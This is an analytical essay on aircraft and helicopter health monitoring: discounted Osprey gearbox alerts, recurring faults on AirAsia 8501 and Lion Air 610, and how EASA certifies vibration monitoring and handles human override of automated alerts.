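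A count of flying hours can correct some of this bias. ANSV, the Italian investigation agency, took part in the G-CIMU inquiry because the AW139 is an Italian design. It objected to the label "serious incident", partly because the damage was found on the ground, and noted that the type had flown about 4.7 million hours without an accident that might involve this bearing. The two known failures, in 2012 and 2022, amount to about one per 2.3 million flying hours. A reader of the G-CIMU report who skipped ANSV's letter could easily think the failure was more common.

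However, the flying hours do not show how many other bearings were close to failing. Mechanics had rejected a number of AW139 bearings because they felt rough, had too much play or leaked grease, and operators normally threw them away. According to ANSV, operators must now return suspect bearings to Leonardo, but few have arrived, and those showed no deterioration. Accident Investigation Board Norway found a similar gap in the evidence on the Super Puma. Only a few second-stage planet gears reached their intended life without being rejected, and Airbus Helicopters did not routinely examine the rejected gears to find out what was wrong.

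Four days after the discovery on G-CIMU, mechanics removed a bearing from another AW139, G-CKYP, because it had failed an inspection. The AAIB was already investigating G-CIMU, so it had a laboratory examine this bearing instead of letting it be thrown away. The laboratory found fatigue damage on the surfaces where the balls run, possibly because debris had got in. The mechanics had caught a developing fault in a part that the HUMS did not monitor.

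## Osprey and airliner investigations: warnings discounted and tests passed

In most of the helicopter cases, nobody saw a clear alert in time to act on it. The crew of a US Air Force CV-22B Osprey saw six alerts about one gearbox in 31 minutes and looked up what they meant, but were still in the air when the gearbox failed 18 minutes later. The aircraft crashed into the sea off Yakushima, Japan, on 29 November 2023, killing all eight people on board.

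The Osprey has an engine at each wingtip that drives a large rotor through a gearbox. The engines and rotors point upwards for take-off and landing, as on a helicopter, and tilt forwards so that the aircraft can cruise like an aeroplane. If one gearbox stops driving its rotor, the other rotor keeps pulling and the aircraft can roll over within seconds.

### Six alerts in 31 minutes

Each gearbox has three chip detectors. When a detector catches metal particles, the system burns them off with an electric current. If the burn works, the cockpit display shows a "chip burn" advisory in white text, without a sound. If three attempts in a row fail, a "chips" caution appears in yellow with a tone. Burning saves crews from landing because of harmless specks, but it doesn't stop a gear that is breaking up from shedding more particles.

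The times below come from the U.S. Air Force's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* (2024):

| Local time | Event | Flight manual | What the crew did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13:50 | First chip burn | No instruction to land | Acknowledged it |
| 13:51 | Second chip burn | No instruction to land | Reviewed the checklist about three minutes later |
| 14:03 | Third chip burn | Land as soon as practical | Continued towards Okinawa and watched for other signs |
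| 14:09 | Fourth chip burn | Land as soon as practical | Continued, and worked on a faulty intelligence receiver |
| 14:18 | Fifth chip burn | Land as soon as practical | Continued |
| 14:21 | Chips caution | Land as soon as possible | Turned towards Yakushima, about 60 miles away |
| 14:36 | "Chip detector fail" | Caution still in force | Pilot took the earlier warnings for errors |
| 14:39 | Gearbox failed | | Lost control |

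"As soon as practical", the mildest of the manual's three landing instructions, means that extended flight is not recommended but the pilot decides where and when to land. When the third advisory appeared, the aircraft was about 10 miles from an air base at Kanoya, on the Japanese mainland, with almost 300 nautical miles of open water ahead. The crew did not discuss Kanoya. The pilot radioed the other Osprey in the formation that he had three chip burns and would continue.

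The crew had already dealt with several other alerts that day. A software glitch made the mission computer restart three times, which led to a 29-step checklist in flight and a string of failure messages on the ground. These alerts might have produced the cry-wolf effect, although the cockpit recording cannot establish that they did.

Before deciding how serious the advisories were, the crew looked for secondary signs, as Osprey pilots normally do. The gearbox's oil temperature and pressure were normal, and the crew trusted those readings while doubting the advisories. Investigators later found that the temperature and pressure had stayed normal until the gearbox failed, so the gauges could not have revealed the crack.

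The aircraft's health monitoring system had recorded better evidence. It picked up vibration in the left-hand drive system five minutes before the first advisory. It then recorded vibration from the bearing of a pinion, one of five small gears in the section that later broke up. Military.com, which obtained an unreleased safety report, writes in *Pilots, Family Members Say Crew Is Being Unfairly Blamed* (2024) that vibration rose tenfold after the first advisory and stayed high. The crew did not know about the vibration because staff could read the data only after landing.

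Michael Conley, the general who led the Air Force investigation, told reporters that he did not think the vibration data would have made a significant difference. That is hard to accept entirely, because the crew were looking for this kind of secondary sign. The manual told crews to land immediately, or ditch if over water, when a chips caution came with abnormal secondary signs. A vibration reading could therefore have changed which instruction applied, as well as the pilot's opinion. But a vibration display might also have produced false alarms, and pilots might have learned to discount those too.

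About three minutes before the gearbox failed, the "chip detector fail" message appeared. The pilot said he was no longer worried because he assumed a faulty detector had caused the earlier warnings. The flight engineer reminded him that the chips caution was still showing. According to ABC News' *Japan Osprey crash caused by cracks in a gear and pilot's decision*, Conley explained that the detector had caught so many chips that it could not keep up. In laboratory tests, the left-hand detectors gave normal electrical readings again once technicians had removed the debris, which supports his explanation.

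The pilot's guess was natural, since the message could mean either a broken detector or an overloaded one. His mistake probably caused little delay, because he had already decided to land and was waiting for an airliner to take off. It could have affected only the last three minutes.

### Was the crew to blame?

The board named two causes, the failure of the gearbox and the pilot's decisions. It criticised him for continuing after the third advisory and for choosing Yakushima after the caution when there were closer places to land, including a runway on the island of Satsuma-Iojima, about 36 nautical miles away. The board also blamed poor teamwork. The co-pilot hinted at his unease but never stated it, and the pilot turned down his suggestion to use a map tool to find the nearest airfield. Supervisors had allowed the pilot to command the airborne part of the exercise as well as his own aircraft,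 which the board thought had distracted him from the gearbox.

Other Osprey pilots and the victims' relatives told Military.com that the blame was unfair. Chip burns are common enough that pilots often do not regard them as critical, and one of the pilots on the accident flight recalled an earlier flight with more than 100 in about 15 minutes and no other trouble. The crew followed a manual that let them continue, and they looked for secondary signs. Steven Rudder, a retired Marine Corps general and former helicopter pilot, said that as far as he knew they had done "all the right things". Conley himself compared a chip burn to a car's "check engine" light.

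The crew's decision to continue is easiest to defend before the caution, when the manual gave the pilot discretion, but that discretion did not make continuing a good choice. At an assumed cost of $100,000, landing at Kanoya and inspecting the gearbox would have been worthwhile if it had more than about one chance in 900 of saving the $91.9 million aircraft, even ignoring the eight lives.

Finishing this calculation requires the share of flights with three chip burns that would end in a crash if the crew continued, which nobody seems to have published. In ABC News' *Weak spots in metal may have led to fatal Osprey crash*, the Associated Press counts 60 reported incidents with these gearboxes in five years, at least 41 of which included signs of chips. One fatal crash in 41 incidents would be a rate well above one in 900. But crews may have reported only a small share of the chip burns that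 cleared on their own, and most of those flights may have had just one or two burns. The pilot could not have worked out such a small risk from his own experience either.

The crew's decisions after the caution are harder to defend. The manual still left pilots some discretion over water, but the crew did not discuss any alternative to Yakushima. The co-pilot estimated that they would be overhead in about 11 minutes, which was roughly six minutes before the gearbox failed. They then flew a normal circuit instead of a straight approach and waited for the airliner. The pilot did not tell the controllers that he had an emergency until they asked. An immediate approach might have saved everyone, but the gearbox failed while the rotors were tilting up for landing. If that movement added to the load, an earlier approach might have broken the gear earlier.

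The crew used their own judgement to discount a series of correct alerts. This was easier because the rule they followed treated three such alerts as a reason for caution but not necessarily for landing.

### What the programme office knew

The rule depended on how dangerous the engineers thought chips were. Safety assessments by the military office that manages the Osprey had found that the gearbox's internal parts were unlikely to fail but could destroy the aircraft if they did. The office did not always act on these assessments or share them with the Air Force, Navy and Marine Corps, and it did not change how crews trained for gearbox alerts. The board found that these omissions substantially contributed to the accident.

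The Air Current, an aviation trade publication, also reports that the assessments assumed pilots would land promptly after a chip alert, although the manual gave them considerable discretion. In effect, the pilots were relying on the gearbox to last when the analysts had assumed they would land. Each group's confidence would have seemed reasonable to anyone who did not know what the other was assuming.

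Engineers at Bell, which builds the Osprey with Boeing, had also overestimated how long a damaged gearbox could keep running. According to The Air Current, ground tests showed that an Osprey could run for more than eight hours with a cracked pinion in the gearbox's low-speed section. The engineers assumed that the high-speed section, which has five pinions, could also keep working after losing one. On the accident flight, that section failed 49 minutes after the first chip burn.

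Mechanics had checked the gearbox's chip detectors at the last major inspection, 67.6 flight hours earlier, and found no debris. Conley told the Associated Press that the gearbox is sealed, so ground crews cannot open it to examine the gears. He thought they could not have detected the problem. Engineers suspect that microscopic impurities in the steel started the crack, but the damage was too great to confirm this. They knew of seven earlier cracks in related gears that probably had the same cause.

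### A gear that shed no chips

After the crash, the Air Force told crews to land as soon as practical after one chip burn and as soon as possible after two. On the accident flight, the stricter instruction would have applied at 13:51, when the aircraft was near Miyazaki airport and the gearbox was more than 48 minutes from failing. Crews will make more unnecessary landings under the new rule, but those landings do little harm compared with the loss of an aircraft.

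The new rule can help only if a failing gear sheds metal. On 20 November 2024, an Osprey was flying a few hundred feet above the ground near Melrose Air Force Range in New Mexico when its left gearbox began to lose oil pressure. The crew had received no chip alert. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Impurities in Metal Gear Led to CV-22 Mishap; Crew Actions Mitigated Damage* reports that a gear had cracked around an impurity 0.055 inches long. A section with eight teeth broke off and punched a hole in the gearbox. Messages about falling oil pressure, the gearbox and the engine appeared within seconds, and within 13 seconds the crew had decided to land. They landed hard in a cattle pasture, but nobody was seriously injured.

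Investigators partly credited the quick landing in New Mexico in 2024 to the squadron's heightened awareness of risk after the earlier accidents. That is plausible, but the two crews faced very different situations. The New Mexico crew had several consistent, alarming messages and a field below them, while the crew off Japan had intermittent advisories, normal gauges and water below them. The quick landing is therefore weak evidence that the New Mexico crew had better judgement, or that they would have turned back after a third chip burn.

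The mishap is better evidence of the limits of chip detectors. A January 2024 safety assessment by the programme had already described a crack that could drain the gearbox without producing chips. Crews could do little with that information in flight because they had no sign of a problem until the gear broke. The programme had not classed the gear as one whose failure alone could bring down the aircraft, and the Osprey did stay controllable long enough to land.

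### Slow repairs to known weaknesses

Later reviews found that the programme had often identified a weakness years before it caused an accident. According to Defense One (2025), the Navy's aviation command, NAVAIR, counted 12 accidents of the most serious class in four years. In five of them, the programme had already listed the risk but not resolved it in time. NAVAIR also found that failure by aircrew and maintenance staff to follow procedures was a "consistent causal or contributing factor" (The Aviationist, *U.S. Navy and GAO Reports Fault Material Issues, Poor Coordination Between Services*, 2025).

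GAO's *Osprey Aircraft* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about known risks. Half of the 28 unresolved serious and medium risks to the aircraft's systems were about nine years old or older. From 2020 to 2025, the services also held no joint conference where crews could compare emergency procedures, so a squadron that had learned to take chip burns more seriously had no routine way to tell the others.

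Dougherty and Walsh (2026) told Congress in *V-22 Program Update* that the Osprey programme had started installing gearboxes made of purer steel in January 2026. NAVAIR recommended completing the change by 2033. In January 2025, the Navy also ordered up to 91 kits of a new gearbox vibration monitor, enough for about a fifth of the three services' 417 Ospreys, with the work due to finish by December 2026 (Aviation Today, 2025). The Associated Press reported that the programme was working on a way to show pilots vibration data during flight, which would give them the second sign that the crew off Japan had looked for.

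Dougherty and Walsh, a Navy admiral and a Marine Corps general responsible for the programme, also told Congress that they had closed 24 of NAVAIR's 32 recommendations. GAO still listed all five of its own as open in July 2026. The two counts are compatible because they cover different recommendations and each body has its own test for closing one.

### AirAsia 8501: a fault that kept returning

The Osprey's crew discounted alerts that were correct. In airline maintenance, a correct alert can also go unresolved when a mechanic resets the system, runs its built-in test and closes the log entry because the test passes. The fault then returns on a later flight.

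This happened repeatedly on the Airbus A320 that flew as Indonesia AirAsia flight 8501. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea on 28 December 2014, killing all 162 people on board. In its final report a year later, Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee (KNKT) traced the first problem on the flight to the rudder travel limiter, which restricts how far the rudder can move at high speed. A cracked solder joint in the limiter's electronics was making intermittent contact.

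Maintenance records listed 23 problems with the limiter in the 12 months before the accident, and the problems became more frequent in the last three months. Mechanics had often reset the computers that control the limiter, or run a test, which passed. Three days before the accident, they replaced one of those computers, but the cracked joint was in the limiter itself, and the fault came back. KNKT concluded that the airline's analysis of maintenance data had left a recurring fault unresolved.

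The defect did not make the aircraft uncontrollable. On the accident flight, the fault message appeared four times, and the crew followed the displayed instructions after the first three. Flight recorder data suggest that after the fourth, someone reset the computers using their circuit breakers, which cut their power. The autopilot disconnected, the aircraft lost some of its automatic protections, and it rolled to 54 degrees. The pilots then pulled it into a stall from which they did not recover.

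According to KNKT, the captain had watched an engineer reset the same circuit breakers on the ground three days earlier and had asked whether he could do it himself. The engineer told him he could if the instruction appeared on the aircraft's display. The reset was ineffective on the ground and dangerous in flight. If investigators have interpreted the recorder data correctly, the maintenance staff had unintentionally shown the captain a way to silence the message.

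The passed test alone does not explain the accident. Better maintenance would have removed the distraction, but the distraction led to a crash because of how the pilots handled the aircraft. The findings also do not establish that the mechanics trusted the test over their own evidence. They may have suspected that the fault would return but had neither the time nor the spare part to pursue it.

### Lion Air 610: a new sensor with an old error

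The Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX that crashed off Jakarta on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board, had also had recurring faults. In the days before the accident, warning flags had replaced the speed and altitude readings on the captain's display. Mechanics ran tests and resets, but the flags returned. On 28 October, an engineer in Denpasar replaced the left angle-of-attack sensor, a small vane that measures the angle at which the air meets the aircraft.

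KNKT's final report of 2019 supports his choice of part. Examination of the old sensor after the accident found an intermittent break in its internal wiring. But the replacement gave readings that were wrong by about 21 degrees. A repair workshop in Florida had introduced the error during an earlier overhaul without noticing it. KNKT thought a wrongly set switch on the workshop's test instrument could have caused the error. If so, the workshop had measured the sensor against a false zero, and the sensor would have passed the test despite the error.

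The engineer in Denpasar should have been able to detect such a large error with the installation test, in which a mechanic moves the vane to known positions and reads the resulting angles. He did not record the readings, and KNKT could not establish that he had done the test successfully. This case differs from the cracked joint on the AirAsia aircraft because a suitable test existed, but nobody can be sure that the engineer did it as the manual required.

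On the next flight, to Jakarta, the captain's control column shook continuously, falsely warning of a stall, and software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. The crew switched off the electric trim that MCAS used and landed safely. In the technical log, the captain reported that the speed and altitude readings disagreed and that a pressure warning light had come on. He did not mention the shaking column or the trim.

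The engineer in Jakarta worked on the problems recorded in the log. He flushed parts of the system that measures air pressure, cleaned an electrical connector, and got satisfactory results from the ground tests. The test of the speed readings could hardly have exposed the faulty vane. In flight, the aircraft's computers use the angle of attack to correct speed and altitude, so a wrong angle makes the readings on the two sides disagree. When the aircraft is parked, both sides show almost no speed, and no steady airflow holds the vanes at a meaningful angle.

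The aircraft crashed on its next flight, after MCAS again pushed the nose down in response to the false angle reading. KNKT listed nine contributing factors, most of which did not concern maintenance. Boeing had designed MCAS to rely on one sensor, assumed that pilots would respond to it quickly, and left it out of the manuals. The alert meant to warn of disagreement between the two angle-of-attack sensors did not work on this aircraft. If it had, it might have led the Jakarta engineer to the right part. The accident crew also struggled to coordinate their response to several simultaneous warnings.

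MCAS could not check the sensor's reading against another source, so it acted on the reading as a person with complete automation bias would have done. The pilots had to judge whether the reading was right without knowing that the system existed.

### What a passed test can establish

Passing a ground test is much weaker evidence against an intermittent fault than against a permanent one, because an intermittent fault may be absent during the test. In a hypothetical case, there is a 70% chance that a unit is faulty after a pilot's report, and the test never fails a sound unit. If the fault would be permanent and the test detects 95% of such faults, a pass reduces the chance to about 10%. If the fault would be intermittent and the test detects only 20% of such faults, the same result reduces the chance only to about 65%.

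Repeating the test in the same hangar may reveal almost nothing new, because the conditions that hid the fault once will probably hide it again. A mechanic might learn more by warming or cooling the unit, moving the wiring while watching the reading, or examining data from the flight on which the fault appeared. Each time the fault returns after a pass, he should have less confidence in the test. By the tenth time, the test's record on that aircraft is better evidence than its latest result. But he can see that record only if someone links the log entries, which different people at different airports may have closed separately.

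Calibration errors are also hard to detect because many built-in tests check only that a sensor is connected, that its signal is within a possible range and that its circuits agree. A vane that is wrong by 21 degrees can meet all of those conditions. To find the error, someone has to compare the vane's reading with a known angle or with the reading from another sensor in the same air.

A reset makes a later test result harder to interpret. It may clear a software error, so that the system correctly passes the test, or it may only erase the message and leave a cracked joint that caused it. Mechanics could preserve some of the evidence by saving the fault data before the reset and recording that they only reset the system, so that the next mechanic knows nobody found a cause.

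The maintenance instructions may allow a mechanic to stop once the test passes, and he risks blame if he delays a flight to keep troubleshooting and finds nothing. An airline that wants him to persist has to give him a reason he can write down, such as a rule that he cannot close a fault that has returned three times on the basis of a passed test alone.

### Errors without a machine's advice

One might object that mechanics also missed faults and misread evidence before computers advised them. In *Judgemental errors in aviation maintenance*, Illankoon and Tretten (2019) found that biased judgement had contributed to the six accidents they studied. The biases included optimism; "theory-induced blindness", in which people overlook evidence that does not fit an explanation they have accepted; and substitution, in which they answer an easier question instead of a hard one. The researchers also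 found that one bias could lead to another.

The cited American accident reports mostly describe manual work. One concerns Alaska Airlines flight 261, which crashed off California in January 2000, killing 88 people, after the threads wore away in a part that moved its tailplane. More than two years earlier, a mechanic had measured the wear in that part at the permitted limit and planned to replace it. The next shift repeated the measurement several times, obtained a lower figure and returned the aircraft to service. The National Transportation Safety Board attributed the later failure to insufficient lubrication and also found weaknesses in the method of measuring wear. Much like the mechanics in Indonesia, those at Alaska Airlines had a reason to doubt a test that the part had passed, but their instrument was a simple gauge.

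Another cited report concerns a Chalk's Ocean Airways Grumman seaplane that lost a wing off Miami in 2005, killing all 20 people on board. Mechanics had repeatedly dealt with fuel leaks from the wing, but the leaks were signs of structural cracks that earlier repairs had not fixed. On an Air Midwest aircraft that crashed in 2003, a mechanic had skipped steps in the procedure for adjusting the elevator cable, and the inspector supervising him had agreed to skip them. Like the co-pilots in Skitka's experiment, the inspector did not provide an independent check.

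These cases show that unaided mechanics can judge badly, but not that they judge worse than mechanics with computers. Illankoon and Tretten deliberately looked for accidents that involved errors of judgement, so the selection bias found in all accident reports is especially strong here. It is also easier to label a decision as optimistic after an aircraft has crashed.

The errors in the two groups of cases are also similar enough to cast doubt on some explanations that blame the machine. On both the seaplane, which had no diagnostic computer, and the A320, which had one, people closed a recurring defect without finding its cause. Without the computer, the engineer in Jakarta would still have had an incomplete log entry and a parked aircraft on which the fault did not appear. A log entry that mentioned the shaking control column would have helped him more than removing the computer.

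## What regulators require before monitoring may replace an inspection

Unlike accident investigators, regulators have to judge a monitoring system before something goes wrong. They are most cautious about maintenance credits, which allow mechanics to stop making a check or make it less often, because the system then has to catch what the check would have caught.

EASA's *CS-29 Amendment 12* (December 2024) gives detailed guidance on vibration monitoring for large helicopters. EASA's expectations depend on the system's purpose. A system that only supplies extra information needs little more than a safe installation. Some operating rules, such as the European one for offshore flights, require monitoring in addition to normal maintenance, and EASA expects these systems to have a reasonable chance of detecting problems early. When a system is used for maintenance credit, the helicopter's airworthiness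 depends on it, so EASA expects tests.

### Replacing one manual check

Suppose mechanics turn a helicopter's tail rotor bearing by hand every 50 flight hours to feel for roughness. The manufacturer wants to replace this check with a vibration indicator that staff review at least every 15 flight hours. If the bearing fails, the helicopter will probably crash. The example is invented, but the reference values that follow are EASA's.

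The manufacturer first has to define the credit by specifying the bearing, the kind of damage, the vibration the damage causes and the check the indicator will replace. It then has to show how fast the damage develops. The shortest time between the damage becoming clearly detectable and the helicopter becoming unsafe has to be at least three times the longest interval between reviews. For this bearing, the minimum is 45 flight hours, which gives staff three chances to see an alert.

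EASA asks for "very high chances" of an alert each time the software compares the indicator with its threshold, but gives no percentage. A manufacturer can demonstrate this by calculating the lowest readings that a damaged bearing might plausibly give, allowing for differences between helicopters, and showing that even these exceed the threshold. Three independent checks that each had a 90% chance of catching a fault would together miss only one fault in 1,000, but the checks may not be independent, because a badly mounted accelerometer could spoil all three.

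For a failure that could destroy the helicopter, EASA suggests between four and seven tests or equivalent cases from service. It counts evidence of how fast the damage grows separately from evidence that the system detects it. The number falls if the signal is simple, the warning comes well before the failure or an independent check remains. Even seven is a small sample, because a system that detects only 65% of faults would have about a 5% chance of detecting all seven. With only four tests, that chance would be about 18%.

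EASA expects manufacturers to use the tests to explain the physics and show how much the readings vary, not just to report a pass or a failure. It also wants safety factors to cover the remaining uncertainty. The evidence is therefore only as good as the manufacturer's understanding of the damage, which can be wrong, as it was when the designers of LN-OJF's gearbox thought they understood how its gears would crack.

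The manufacturer must also consider how much needless work the indicator will cause. EASA distinguishes alerts that staff dismiss after studying the data from alerts that send mechanics to work on a sound part. Its targets are for more than one alert in five to lead to maintenance, and for needless jobs to average less than one per 1,000 flight hours across the fleet.

Those targets are strict. In 2008, Bristow's existing HUMS raised 1,749 alerts in 11,096 flying hours. If one in five had led to maintenance, that would have meant about 350 jobs, of which no more than 11 could have been needless under the targets. Repeated alerts about the same problem make the comparison rough, but a system would clearly have to raise far fewer alerts to qualify.

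The targets also measure workload without accounting for the value of the inspections. The hypothetical monitor described earlier would exceed the limit about tenfold on one-hour flights if mechanics inspected after every alert, even though the inspections would be well worth their cost.

The data must reach the analyst intact, which is hard to ensure because the ground software often runs on ordinary commercial computers. EASA recommends safeguards such as checksums, which reveal a corrupted file, and an independent way to verify the result where an error would have the most serious consequences. As good practice, the system should record a full set of data on every flight with more than 30 minutes of steady flying.

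The maintenance instructions have to state how long the system may be out of use when data are missing, and what replaces it in the meantime. For the bearing, the replacement would probably be the old hand check. But a mechanic who does that check only once a year, when a sensor breaks, gets little practice at recognising roughness.

The guidance makes approval easier if the manufacturer keeps part of the manual check, so it is easier to postpone a mechanic's check than to abolish it. If a hidden failure of the monitoring could lead to the loss of the helicopter and there is no other safeguard, the target is no more than one such failure per billion flight hours. An independent check that gives at least one opportunity to find the damage relaxes the target to one per 10 million.

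Manufacturers thought an earlier draft was too strict. In EASA's *Comment-Response Document (CRD) 2022-03* (2024), Airbus Helicopters multiplied the permitted probability of damage by the permitted probability of a monitoring failure and got one in 100 trillion per flight hour, compared with the usual limit of one in a billion for a catastrophic failure. Airbus Helicopters warned that companies would not build such monitoring systems, and EASA moved to a more gradual scale.

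### What the first years of service can reveal

After approval, the manufacturer normally follows the system through a controlled introduction. EASA recommends at least eight helicopters, two operators, two years and 5,000 flight hours. For the bearing, that amount of flying would test some things much better than others:

| Measure | Target | Meaning over 5,000 flight hours |
|---|---|---|
| Needless jobs after an alert | Fewer than 1 per 1,000 flight hours | Fewer than 5 |
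| Reviews with missing data | Fewer than 0.1% | None in about 330 reviews |
| Faults identified | 100% | Probably no fault to identify |

If the damage occurs once in 100,000 flight hours, there is only about a 5% chance of seeing even one case during the introduction. It is therefore a good test of false alarms and data handling but a poor test of missed faults. Operators can also start using the credit before the introduction ends, unless EASA has agreed otherwise.

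Examining the parts that mechanics reject might reveal missed faults over a longer period. EASA's draft included a standing procedure under which operators would have verified the condition of parts removed after an alarm and told the manufacturer about failures that occurred without one. One commenter objected that this went beyond the scope of airworthiness rules, and EASA agreed to delete the procedure. The final guidance still recommends similar checks in narrower circumstances, such as setting thresholds for systems that an operating rule requires.

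Manufacturers also asked how EASA would make operators send them the data for the introduction. EASA acknowledged the concern and passed it to another department.

### Rules for helicopters and for airliners

These reference values are guidance, and a manufacturer may propose another method. The underlying specification, in EASA's *Easy Access Rules for Large Rotorcraft (CS-29)* (2022), says that if a manufacturer asks EASA to certify a vibration monitoring system, the system must be "a reliable means of early detection" for the failures it monitors. Amendment 12 changed only the guidance on how to meet that standard.

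Compliance is voluntary unless the system serves a credit or an operating rule. EASA's *Explanatory Note to ED Decision 2024/009/R* (2024) gives this as a reason the agency could not develop measures to monitor or evaluate the amendment's effects. This is unconvincing, because EASA could at least count the credits it approves and ask what happened to the parts.

In the United States, the guidance for helicopters is MG 15, a section of FAA advisory circular 29-2C. According to Meissner and colleagues, the FAA expects applicants to describe the intended use, understand the physics, choose a suitable validation method and plan a controlled introduction. EASA no longer recognises MG 15 for certifying vibration monitoring, so a manufacturer that wants approval from both authorities may have to prepare two cases. Meissner and colleagues also write that both authorities exclude potentially catastrophic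 failures. This does not match Amendment 12, which suggests how many tests to run for such failures.

Large airliners have no equivalent guidance. Their manufacturers derive scheduled tasks using an industry method called MSG-3, which starts with the consequences of each failure. An international policy board has set out a way to choose monitoring over a scheduled task if the monitoring is effective, but Meissner and colleagues found no explanation of how to show that it is. Another FAA circular, AC 43-218, lists subjects such as data transmission and the qualifications of ground staff, but leaves the details to the company that holds the design approval.

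The standards body SAE has published a ten-step process that includes comparing monitoring with human inspection, but it does not specify how to measure the monitoring system's performance. Without that measurement, nobody can tell whether replacing an inspection with monitoring improves safety. For example, a system that finds 90% of faults would be better than an inspection that finds 70%, but worse than one that finds 96%.

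### The dispute over warnings to crews

A longer warning or a stricter review schedule helps only if someone sees the data before the next flight. After the G-WNSR accident, in which the pilots flew on without knowing about the exceedances, the AAIB recommended that EASA require near real-time analysis of vibration data and that crews have access to any exceedance "at least before take-off and after landing".

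Amendment 12 allows such displays but does not require them. According to the explanatory note, EASA has nevertheless addressed the recommendation. EASA replied to the AAIB in February 2025 that its rulemaking group, made up of the agency and all the manufacturers of large helicopters, considered a requirement "not justified and potentially counterproductive". The AAIB judged the reply "Not Adequate".

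EASA's main argument is that manufacturers would find it very difficult to prove in-flight alerts reliable enough to justify an immediate landing. This is a serious concern over the North Sea, where a loose sensor could lead a crew to ditch a sound helicopter full of passengers. But the AAIB replied that it had deliberately avoided asking for in-flight warnings. A pilot who sees an alert while on a platform can stay there and telephone an engineer.

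The recommendation's wording may have contributed to the misunderstanding. The AAIB asked for warnings before take-off and after landing "as a minimum", which suggests it would have welcomed more. Even so, EASA could have rejected warnings in flight and still required the minimum.

EASA did not explain in its reply why warnings on the ground would be counterproductive, but false alarms could be a reason. The AAIB asked for crews to see *any* exceedance. If alerts were as frequent as those from Bristow's HUMS in 2008, a crew would see one about every six flying hours. Some alerts would strand passengers on a platform with no engineer, and crews might begin to discount them, as Osprey crews did with chip burns.

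That is a good reason not to show crews every exceedance, but it only weakly supports withholding the most serious ones. EASA suggests three alert priorities in its guidance, with red for alerts that staff must verify and resolve before the next flight. Showing crews only red alerts would avoid most of the nuisance. On G-WNSR, the last reading on the evening before the accident was about ten times the threshold.

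GPMS, a manufacturer of HUMS equipment, argued in its comments to EASA that real-time alerts are unnecessary because modern systems can give more than 50 hours' warning. Many faults may give that much warning, but G-WNSR's indicator gave only about four hours. EASA suggests reviewing the data at least every 15 flight hours, and at that interval a review would fall within a four-hour warning period for only about 27% of faults. Three chances of detection within four hours would require a review every 80 minutes, but the requirement for three chances applies only to credits.

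Technology does not seem to be the main obstacle to real-time cockpit alerts. The manufacturers' association GAMA told EASA that such alerts were "obviously" feasible where they would call for milder action, such as reducing power or landing as soon as practicable. The EC225's manufacturer added a cockpit warning after the 2012 ditchings. EASA's guidance also suggests displays before take-off or after landing for damage that leaves little time between detection and failure.

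The remaining disagreement is about who should decide when such a display is necessary. EASA leaves this to the manufacturer, which works well if the manufacturer knows how quickly the part can fail, but badly if a failure develops faster than anyone expected. The AAIB's case for warnings on the ground is therefore stronger, provided that they are limited to serious alerts.

The AAIB had also recommended research into collecting vibration data more often. EASA at first agreed, but in December 2025 it declined, saying that modern systems complete a collection cycle within minutes and that the real limit is the need for steady flight. The AAIB accepted that answer as adequate.

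### Artificial intelligence and the right to override

EASA's helicopter guidance already covers some machine learning. To get a credit for software that learns what normal vibration looks like, a manufacturer has to provide the same evidence as for a simple threshold. Without that evidence, staff may not rely on the software for a credited part, even to help decide how to respond to an ordinary alert. A mechanic therefore cannot use an unproven program as grounds to dismiss an alert about the bearing.

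Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which is binding law, requires that people overseeing a high-risk system be able to disregard or override its output. In aviation, however, the Act's requirements for high-risk systems take effect mainly through aviation rules, which EASA is still preparing.

AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reports that EASA published its first proposal in November 2025, which covers software that assists people or works in a team with them. EASA describes the proposal as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the Act. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to add the general framework to the rules for each part of aviation. A mechanic cannot rely on the first proposal for legal rights.

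Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* lists human oversight among the elements of the framework and quotes EASA as saying it would classify systems by their level of authority. EASA has also drafted a third issue of its concept paper on AI, which is guidance too, and invited comments on the draft until 12 August 2026. The American documents that Meissner and colleagues review concern health monitoring in general, not AI specifically.

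EASA's scale of AI levels describes how much authority people keep, but does not grant that authority. At level 2A, software carries out actions automatically while people retain full authority. At level 3A, people can override only selected decisions, and only when the system alerts them. Approved instructions may require a mechanic to follow a recommendation even at a level described as leaving people full authority.

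Under Amendment 12, staff can use their judgement mainly when verifying an alert, a step that EASA's suggested scheme includes even for red alerts. They have no general right to overrule an alert, and EASA's target is for them to resolve 100% of alerts within the written procedures. A mechanic who finds a loose sensor can follow the instructions for a faulty sensor, but he cannot overrule the alert simply because he believes the gearbox is sound. This restriction makes sense for a crack that he could not see or feel, but less sense if he has found good evidence that the instructions do not mention.

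### Testing the person and the system together

The process EASA wants to assess runs from recording the vibration to confirming the alert and correcting the fault, so it includes the work of analysts and mechanics. Meissner and colleagues quote a narrower FAA definition, in which the process ends when the system has produced a meaningful result, but they add that certification has to consider the process up to the final intervention.

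The European guidance does not require a trial in which engineers receive realistic data and decide whether to ground the helicopter. It calls for an assessment of workload and human factors for cockpit displays, where applicable, and requires alerts in the ground software to be prominent, accessible and intelligible. One objective of the controlled introduction is that handling alerts should not increase the risk of errors, but the suggested measures count false alarms, time out of service and the share of alerts that lead to maintenance, rather than errors.

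The measure of faults identified comes closest to testing the monitoring system and staff together, because EASA's definition of the monitoring approach includes the procedures that staff follow. If an engineer overlooked a visible alert, the fault could count as a miss. But this can be tested only when a fault occurs, and there may be none in 5,000 flight hours.

On G-WNSR, the requirement for a prominent alert would probably have ruled out a graph on which the engineer had to find the peak himself. EASA measures usability by asking operators for "consistent positive feedback". Such feedback might not have exposed the problem with the graph, because the engineer had never seen an exceedance before that evening and so had no reason to complain that he could not zoom in on a peak.

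The manufacturer could test this without waiting for a fault in service. Its tests for a maintenance credit already produce vibration data from damaged parts. It could load that data into the ground software along with data from sound parts, have engineers review it all on an ordinary night shift, and count how many damaged parts they would allow to fly.
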